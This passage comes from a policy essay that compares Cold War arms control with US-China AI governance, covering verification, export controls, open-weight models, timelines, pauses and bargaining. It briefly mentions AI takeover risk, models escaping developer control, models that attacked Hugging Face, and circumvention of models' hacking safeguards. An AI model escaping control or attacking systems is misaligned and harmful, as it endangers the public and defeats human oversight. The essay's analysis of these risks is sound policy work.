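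The companies also compete with domestic rivals in both the United States and China. An American lab that slows down alone may lose customers to other American labs before it loses any to a Chinese one. The race could therefore continue even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely. But a government can pass a law to end a race between its own companies, while no authority can impose such a law on two superpowers.

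### Civilian uses and inspections

Vaynman and Volpe argue that almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so it isn't enough to call a technology "dual use". They also ask how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

Distinguishability, or how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian versions of a technology, depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it to military use. If the versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. How much harm this can do by exposing other secrets depends on integration, or how widely the technology is used across a country's military and economy. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks, but an inspector in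 a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and commercial products.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these questions to 24 military technologies and compared the answers with the history of arms control. The table gives some of their results, with their forecast for AI in the last row.

| Technology | Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range ballistic missiles since 1970 | Yes | Low | Limits, with various kinds of verification |
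| Cruise missiles | Yes | High in the military, low in the economy | Limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| Nuclear technology | No | Low | Limits, with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Low in the military, high in the economy | A ban without verification |
| AI | No | High in both | They expect efforts at control to fail |

INF missiles such as the Pershing II were easy to tell apart from civilian products, but they were a slightly harder case than intercontinental missiles because armed forces used shorter-range missiles for more purposes. Both governments worried that inspectors would see other weapons, which is one reason they agreed to end the inspections after 13 years.

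Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". Besides biotechnology, they place four technologies in it: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. They found no arms control agreement on any of those four. Motor vehicles are weak evidence, since governments had little interest in limiting them. Satellites are much stronger evidence, because the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Three years later it signed the INF Treaty, which required elaborate inspections,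 so hostility between the two countries cannot fully explain why they failed to restrict anti-satellite weapons.

A technology can also become easier to limit over time. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers in the 1960s failed partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so negotiators could limit them without on-site inspections. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI will become easier to limit in this way, because the differences between military and civilian systems would probably be hidden in their code.

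Their forecast applies best to agreements that ban military uses and permit civilian ones. An agreement about loss of control could ignore that distinction, since a model that escapes is dangerous whether its developer meant it for hospitals or for the Pentagon. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles by range, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. A limit on the largest training runs would apply to every use, so it would restrict civilian work too. Inspectors would still need to know how large each run was, and they might see secrets while finding out.

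### The ban on biological weapons

Biological weapons are the closest Cold War parallel to frontier AI, because making them could kill the maker's own people and the same science produced vaccines. The United States kept lethal agents to deter a biological attack and to retaliate if one came. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon gave them up, explaining in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (State Department, 1969), issued the same day, renamed the remaining program the "Biological Research Program".

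Nixon reversed the arm-and-negotiate hedge by giving up biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet concession. According to the State Department, he hoped this would prepare the way for an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It prohibited countries from making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that had no peaceful justification, but it had no inspectors to check whether a laboratory's work was peaceful.

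The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. An outsider who saw its fermenters could not have been sure whether they were for medicine or weapons.

In the spring of 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how the machines ran for several hours and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true figure is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

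The leak happened about eight months before NATO's dual-track decision. It is among the clearest Cold War examples of build risk, because people died without an enemy attack or any Soviet attempt to use the weapon. Soviet leaders hid the cause and continued the programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. This gives reason to doubt that a limited AI accident would frighten governments into restraint, although a company would find it harder than the KGB did to hide an accident that harmed outsiders.

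The United States disarmed and its rival cheated. Supporters of arming can cite this, but the deception did the United States little military harm, because the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its officials had doubted that biological weapons were much use. In terms of the earlier example, *L* was small. The people most eager to build advanced AI believe that *L* is enormous, so they would have much more to fear from a secret programme.

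The 1972 ban on biological weapons let drug companies go on making vaccines, but an AI company's most profitable product may be the same model that creates the danger. The programming skill that helps a customer repair software also helps a criminal attack it, and the company cannot easily sell a model that can do only the first.

Frontier AI is easier to control than biological weapons in one respect, because training a frontier model still takes a very large data centre, whereas the Soviet Union could make anthrax in buildings that looked like ordinary factories. The Biological Weapons Convention failed mainly because its ban depended on the purpose of the work and nobody had the job of checking that purpose. An AI agreement based on the size of training runs would avoid part of that problem as long as size remained a good guide to danger.

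### Is arms control a category error for AI?

In a July 2026 article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg reject even this kind of agreement. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. (A note at the end of the article says that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of that passage and that Dodge and Hochberg edited it.) They point out that the same model can help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with a phishing campaign and a biologist with a protein on a single day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete over chips, factories, engineers and electricity, which Dodge and Hochberg consider unsuitable for inspections or ceilings.

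They would have the United States build as fast as possible and deny these inputs to China. They cite independent estimates that the main bottlenecks have a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten years is achievable only with much better enforcement. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Chinese organisations have also tried to rent the chips through cloud services instead of buying them.

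The argument is convincing against any treaty that tries to cap "AI" as a whole, because nobody could count the uses of a general-purpose model and few governments would want to limit most of them. It is less convincing against narrower limits. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on physical hardware, cloud access and even chips already in circulation, and to enforce those controls, officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. If governments can learn enough to deny China chips, they can also learn something useful about whether China is keeping to a limit on large training runs. The denial policy has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but it doesn't restrain American labs or reduce their own build risk.

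AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a related case against copying the system that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. That system works like an export cartel whose members control enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials a country needs to build a bomb. AI has no equivalent material. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, competitors will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. Knowledge and trained models can spread without limit, and companies profit from spreading them.

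The article also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Keeping a country just short of the best models would therefore deny it only part of the benefit. The article instead recommends international standards, following the example of the bodies that oversee aviation and telecommunications.

These points are strongest against trying to keep AI from other countries permanently. But for the hedge to work, two countries that both have AI must limit the most dangerous part of it. The article also concedes that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage. If so, the last steps would matter far more than the earlier ones, and slowing a few frontier developers might be worthwhile even while ordinary AI spread everywhere.

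### What governments can make companies do

Governments can still restrict what privately owned labs do. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials acted after another American company warned them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

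Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models as Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Two weeks later, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department ended the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

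Within 18 days, a government took a leading commercial product off the world market, obtained changes to it and let it return. But the legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had for years told businesses that using software remotely does not count as an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Mike Swift reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026) that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, defended the controls to Congress as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models.

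The administration was also setting up a gentler arrangement. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump asked officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

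Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls on Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received permission for a broad launch about two weeks later. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the leading companies accepted the finished framework in August. The administration had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

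Secret rules are a poor basis for an international bargain because Beijing could not tell what American companies had to do. They also expose companies to political favouritism. A public law would solve both problems, but Congress would have to pass it.

A more serious weakness for the hedge is that these measures mostly control who may use a finished model. Build risk begins earlier, during training and testing, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. The framework applies at release, so it would not cover a model that a lab kept to itself, even if the lab could use it to develop the next one. The June order selects which models to cover by their hacking abilities, not by the danger of losing control of them. The Commerce Department's AI centre also tests models for biological and chemical dangers before release, under voluntary agreements described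 in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Chip controls act at an earlier stage of development. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Governments that agreed on a limit could enforce it through a few suppliers instead of thousands of customers. They already restrict chip sales to China, and could use the same bottleneck to restrict a domestic lab that broke the rules. AI Frontiers warns that the bottleneck is temporary, so governments would have to act while it lasts.

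Some of the companies would welcome limits that also applied to their competitors. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic wants the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" without delay, and OpenAI's Pachocki has also called for coordination to slow development when necessary. The word "lawful" probably refers to competition law, which makes it risky for rival companies to agree to hold back a product. A government could remove that obstacle by setting the limit itself.

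Large companies may also favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and asking for a limit is easier than accepting a particular one. Still, their requests for limits weaken the claim that commercial competition makes restraint impossible. A company that fears being the only one to slow down has a reason to support a rule that slows everyone.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these measures except the control of chips depend on a company keeping its model on its own computers. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. When Anthropic received the order of 12 June, it could switch off Fable for the whole world. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because users can keep their copies. They can also remove the safeguards and share the modified model, and no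 later agreement can undo the release.

China has put open models at the centre of its AI strategy. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open models. American technology companies objected, and the administration took no action. It also left open models out of its vetting framework, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Chinese models therefore face fewer restrictions in the United States than the leading American ones.

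That imbalance makes restraint harder. If Washington delays an American model, customers can switch to a Chinese open model that is nearly as good and costs less. The delayed company loses income, its investors complain, and officials have a reason to relax the rules. AI Frontiers adds that if open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, countries will have less need for the chips that governments are trying to control.

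For now, open models are less capable than the best American ones, so restrictions on a few closed labs still affect the most dangerous systems first. Training a frontier model takes many chips even if its developer plans to release the weights, so governments could limit the next generation of open models before anyone trains them. They would need Beijing's help, and Xi gave a slight hint that this might be possible when he launched China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. He praised openness but also said that AI must always remain under human control, which some experts took as a sign that China might restrict open releases if they became a security problem. Such a restriction would work only on unreleased models, so each new release leaves the American and Chinese governments with less to bargain over.

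## Is there time for negotiation to keep up with the build-up?

How much two governments can still bargain over depends partly on how long they take to agree. NATO's ministers allowed almost four years between their decision and the first deployments, and the treaty took another four. The table shows that timetable and the dates that would follow from it if Washington announced a dual-track decision on AI in December 2026.

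| Step | Date | Months after the decision | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO announces its decision | December 1979 | 0 | December 2026 |
| Formal talks open | November 1981 | 24 | November 2028 |
| First missiles arrive, Soviet delegation walks out | November 1983 | 47 | November 2030 |
| Talks resume | March 1985 | 63 | March 2032 |
| Leaders sign the INF Treaty | December 1987 | 96 | December 2034 |
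| Deadline for destroying the missiles | June 1991 | 138 | June 2038 |

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If negotiations followed NATO's timetable, formal talks would open eight months after that date.

### Why the hedge needed a slow build-up

The 47 months gave both sides a deadline they could plan around. Soviet leaders knew roughly when the missiles would arrive, how many there would be and what would stop the deployment. NATO lost little by waiting, because the missiles were still in development in 1979 and it could not have deployed them much sooner.

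The slow build-up also meant that talks could fail without ruining the chance of a treaty. When the negotiators returned in March 1985, American missiles were in place in Europe, but neither side had gained the ability to win a nuclear war, and both could still withdraw what they had deployed.

AI has no such deadline because nobody knows when the decisive systems will arrive. A country that automated AI research might pull so far ahead that its rival had nothing left to bargain with, or lose control of the resulting AI. Either way, resuming talks fifteen months later would have little point. Christiano has warned of a possible AI takeover within the next three years, which is less time than NATO waited for its first missile.

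### How fast is frontier AI moving?

Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of pretraining loss, using 13 OpenAI models. On OpenAI's scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This is one company's record over a few months, and loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

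The jump may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied a two-year backlog of research at once, using computing power it already had. If so, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out.

Broader measures show a smaller speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

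For diplomats, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. If AI is speeding up AI research, each better model brings the next one sooner, and the time left for talks keeps shrinking. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. On one index of capabilities, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both if Anthropic adopted it later. A single doubling would be easier to manage than a feedback loop, but it would still halve the time negotiators had before any given capability arrived.

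Lifland and colleagues, most of whom belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Until recently, even the most bullish of them saw only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

The group's view of the present has changed just as much. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI development. By November, the group thought that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Forecasts that change this much in nine months are a poor basis for scheduling negotiations, and they could change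 back.

### What a rival can miss between two meetings

The American lead is shorter than any interval in NATO's timetable. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei puts American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models. McGuire's figure of eight months falls within that range. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. But China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to stress how close the race is, and a gap in scores does not convert directly into months. Unreleased models could also make the true gap larger than it looks.

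Even a twelve-month lead is only half as long as the time between NATO's decision and the first formal talks. If the United States stopped building while it negotiated at that speed, and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the lead would be gone before formal talks began.

Chinese labs might not keep up their pace if American companies slowed down, however. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be in that case. Chinese labs get some of their capabilities from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation. If half of their progress depended on new American work, an eight-month lead would last through sixteen months of an American pause. The half is only an illustration, but they are right that a lead does not necessarily shrink by a month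 for every month the leader waits.

Much can change at AI companies between government meetings. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and the next round was due in November. In the meantime, OpenAI paused and then resumed training its most capable models, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

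At the rate Cotra and Denain found after February, loss falls as much in two months as it used to in fourteen. During a walkout as long as the Soviet one, AI would make as much progress as it did in about nine years at the old rate, and the walkout would last longer than the whole American lead. Negotiators could define a dangerous class of models in one round and find at the next that both countries had moved beyond it. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* estimates that new Cold War capabilities generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield, while new AI capabilities arrive every few months.

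### What if there is more time?

Many experts expect AI to develop much more slowly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

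These dates are a useful check on forecasts from people who work on AI risk, but they do not show that negotiators have until 2050. The panel answered before most of the results that alarmed the AI Futures Project. AI could also automate its own development, or escape its developers' control, long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer and architect. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's notes from February, predicts that AI research and development will be 99% automated around 2032.

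Shortages could slow progress too. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would delay their scenario if AI did not make up the difference. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's warning that grid delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back data centres. Money may also run short. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) describes investors' worries about financing and returns.

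A simple calculation shows how much the timeline matters to the hedge. Suppose that every month there is a fixed chance of reaching an agreement, and a separate fixed chance that AI passes a point after which an agreement would come too late. If the average waits are *T* months for the agreement and *M* months for the point of no return, the chance that the agreement comes first is:

*M* / (*M* + *T*)

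The rows below use three of the dates above as if they were average waits, counted from December 2026.

| Point of no return | Agreement takes 96 months on average | 24 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 (*M* = 15) | 14% | 38% | 71% |
| Mid-2032 (*M* = 67) | 41% | 74% | 92% |
| Mid-2050 (*M* = 282) | 75% | 92% | 98% |

On the longest timeline, even talks as slow as NATO's would probably succeed in time. A failed round would be a setback, but the hedge could still work roughly as it did in the 1980s. On the shortest timeline, talks that slow would have about a one-in-seven chance of succeeding in time, so a government that kept building while it talked would in practice be choosing to arm. None of these dates is a known point of no return, and there might still be plenty worth negotiating after an automated AI researcher exists. If there were not, only very fast diplomacy would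 give negotiation a good chance.

Slow talks carry risk even on a long timeline, because build risk adds up over generations of models. At 2% a generation, with a new generation every six months, the total risk would reach about 28% over a 96-month negotiation. The early generations would probably carry less risk than that if dangerous AI were decades away, but a government would need some reason to believe this before it began eight years of building and talking.

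### How much time does one company's pause buy?

Developers can give diplomats more time by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

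Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or eight to twelve hours for each week of delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when the run begins.

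Amodei and Lifland measure different things. Losing six weeks could end Anthropic's lead over a competitor yet barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model. Lifland's measure is the relevant one for a government that wants time to negotiate.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Waiting after every model should gain more time than delaying a single run, because it postpones the speedup each model gives to work on the next. Lifland estimates how much such a wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence.

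| Wait after each new model | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, which a voluntary experiment at one company does not guarantee.

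Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not gain that much time. Even a year or two would be shorter than the time between NATO's decision and its first deployments.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. NATO, by contrast, armed while it negotiated. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. The disagreement depends on how long safety work will take. Lifland expects it to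 take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, however hard it is to get.

### Diplomacy can be fast

Negotiators can reach an arms control agreement in less than eight years. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days later. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

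The three governments could finish negotiating so quickly because they had been arguing since 1958 and knew exactly where they disagreed. They left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the dispute over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Each side could detect most of the remaining kinds of test from outside the other's territory. The Cuban Missile Crisis of the previous October had also given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to want a success. But because the treaty left out underground tests, both superpowers went on using them to develop weapons for decades.

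The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 were faster still. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took American strategic bombers off alert and invited Moscow to respond in kind. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. By July 1992 the United States had brought the withdrawn weapons home.

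Bush and Gorbachev did not need a treaty, because each was ordering his own forces to take steps that were largely safe to take alone. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so short-range weapons meant for a war in central Europe had lost most of their purpose. After the failed coup in Moscow in August, both governments also worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. They accepted each other's pledges without inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its pledges.

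Parts of this could work for AI. The fear of losing control of an AI system resembles the fear of losing control of Soviet warheads, because neither government gains if the other loses control. Washington also showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a leading model almost overnight. But Bush and Gorbachev were mostly giving up weapons they no longer needed, while frontier models are what the United States and China now most want to build. American and Chinese negotiators also haven't spent five years working out exactly where they disagree, as the test ban negotiators had.

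The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 is a closer parallel, because governments quickly suspended something they still wanted to do. President Eisenhower offered in August to suspend American tests once negotiations began, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and had tested the most powerful one ever built by the end of October. The United States could detect those explosions and resumed its own tests within weeks. A government that secretly restarted a training run would give its rival no such signal.

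## Does a lead in AI give the bargaining power that the missiles gave?

Even negotiators who move quickly need something to trade. By 1987 NATO could offer to remove hundreds of missiles that Moscow wanted gone. People who recommend a similar policy for AI often expect the American lead to provide similar bargaining power. McGuire, for instance, thinks that if China were far enough behind, it would negotiate for even modest limits on American AI.

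The missiles gave NATO bargaining power in three ways, and a lead in AI is weaker in each. They threatened the Soviet Union, because a Pershing II fired from West Germany could hit targets there in roughly ten minutes. NATO could withhold them if Moscow agreed to limits. After the two sides signed a treaty, soldiers could destroy them in front of inspectors.

### Threatening, withholding and destroying

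How much a lead in AI threatens a rival depends on what the lead will soon produce. If American models are a few months ahead at writing software, Chinese companies lose some customers and Chinese networks become somewhat easier to attack. If the lead will soon produce a superintelligence that can overpower any army, everything Beijing has is at risk. American officials often talk as though they expect the superintelligence. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), and Trump told reporters the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). The effect on Beijing is closer to what van Hooft and Ellison call "bad fear" than to the gradual pressure of NATO's missiles.

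NATO could also delay deploying a missile without losing it. A Pershing II kept in the United States until the talks ended would have kept its full value. A lead in AI shrinks when the leader stops building and its rival continues, so the United States can't hold back its lead without losing some of it.

The destruction of missiles is harder to compare with AI, because the INF Treaty did not eliminate everything needed to build them. It let each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, and the United States reused Pershing II warheads in aircraft bombs. The United States also still knew how to build Pershings. Destroying the missiles was still worthwhile because a government that broke the treaty would have needed years of production and test flights to rebuild its force, and its rival would probably have noticed.

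A lab that secretly kept a copy of a deleted model could be running it again within hours. If it had deleted every copy, it would need months to retrain the model, and its researchers would already know which methods worked. Data centres are more like missiles, since workers can dismantle them and satellite images can show that they are gone. But the companies that own them have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

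### A leader may not want to bargain

NATO offered equal limits in 1979, and Reagan's zero-zero offer was a version of the same idea. A simple calculation shows why a country that is well ahead might refuse such a deal. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100, the leader would win with probability *p*, and racing costs each side an expected loss of *k*, mainly because of the danger of a catastrophe. Under equal limits, each side has an even chance of the prize, which is worth 50. The leader prefers equal limits to racing if:

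50 > 100*p* − *k*

| Leader's chance of winning a race | Leader accepts equal limits if the expected loss from racing is above |
|---|---|
| 55% | 5 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 40 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, an expected loss of 25 means that racing adds 25 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Someone who counts it as a loss of 1,000 would accept equal limits once racing added 2.5 points. The country that is behind prefers equal limits in every row.

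McGuire is therefore probably right that a longer American lead would make China keener on limits, but it would also make the United States less willing to accept them. The history of the missiles fits this pattern. When Reagan made the zero-zero offer in 1981, the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles of this class in place and NATO had none. Moscow refused, and agreed to the same basic terms only after NATO had deployed its own missiles. On AI, the United States is ahead, as the Soviet Union was then, so Chinese progress might do more to produce an agreement on equal limits than a longer American lead would. But two countries that are level and close to finishing also have the strongest reasons to deploy first.

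The leader could instead propose limits that preserve its advantage. With *p* at 75% and *k* at 10, any deal that gave the leader between 65 and 85 would be better for both countries than a race. But the country behind would have to accept a permanent disadvantage and trust the leader not to exploit it. Chinese officials and newspapers suspect that American proposals for a slowdown are deals of this kind.

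### Did the missiles produce the treaty?

All of this assumes that NATO's missiles worked as a bargaining tool, which historians dispute. Helmut Kohl was sure they did. In his memoirs, quoted in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, he called the deployment Germany's hour of destiny and wrote that if it had failed, West Germany would have drifted away from its allies, and neither German unification nor the collapse of the Warsaw Pact would have followed. Kohl had staked his government on the missiles, so he had reason to think them important. But Gorbachev's memoirs partly support him. Gorbachev called the decision to deploy the SS-20s "an unforgivable adventure" and wrote that the treaty removed a pistol from the Soviet Union's head.

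In *Did "Peace Through Strength" End the Cold War?* (1991), the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen gave most of the credit for the Soviet change of policy to Gorbachev's new thinking about security rather than to Western pressure. The order of events supports him. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, and they made their big concessions only after Gorbachev took power. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev insisted on tying any deal on the missiles to limits on Reagan's plan for defences in space. He dropped that condition in February 1987, although NATO had made no new threat. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, and he asked for nothing in return. A leader willing to do that might have scrapped the SS-20s even if there had been no American missiles to trade for them.

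American views changed as well. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* cites research by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that Reagan stopped seeing Soviet aims as expansionist in 1987 and 1988.

The two explanations can both be right if one accounts for the treaty's terms and the other for its timing. The missiles help to explain the terms, since Gorbachev could not have obtained the destruction of 846 American missiles if the Americans had not built them. His change of course better explains why Moscow signed in 1987 and not in 1983. If so, the arming track gave NATO something to trade but could not make Moscow willing to negotiate. A government that built AI to gain bargaining power might wait years for a more willing Chinese leader, and the risk from building it would accumulate in the meantime.

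NATO had also offered to trade away missiles it believed it needed, and its public communiqué left out or reworded parts of the strategic reasoning for them. In May 1979 the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt told the American senator Joe Biden that "in the end it will be necessary to acquire some hardware". In 1987, after leaving office, Schmidt published a newspaper article whose title described the zero option as in Germany's interest.

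Lutsch, who reconstructs this paradox, calls the zero outcome a scenario of high impact and low probability. It was easier for the allies to keep offering zero while Moscow seemed unlikely to accept it. American officials have avoided the risk of having such an offer accepted over AI, but only because they have ruled out trading away their lead. They say openly that they intend to keep it, so Beijing has little reason to think that concessions would persuade them to give up any part of it.

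### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. At the May summit in Beijing, the delegations discussed keeping criminals and terrorists from using the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent said China was interested because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading.

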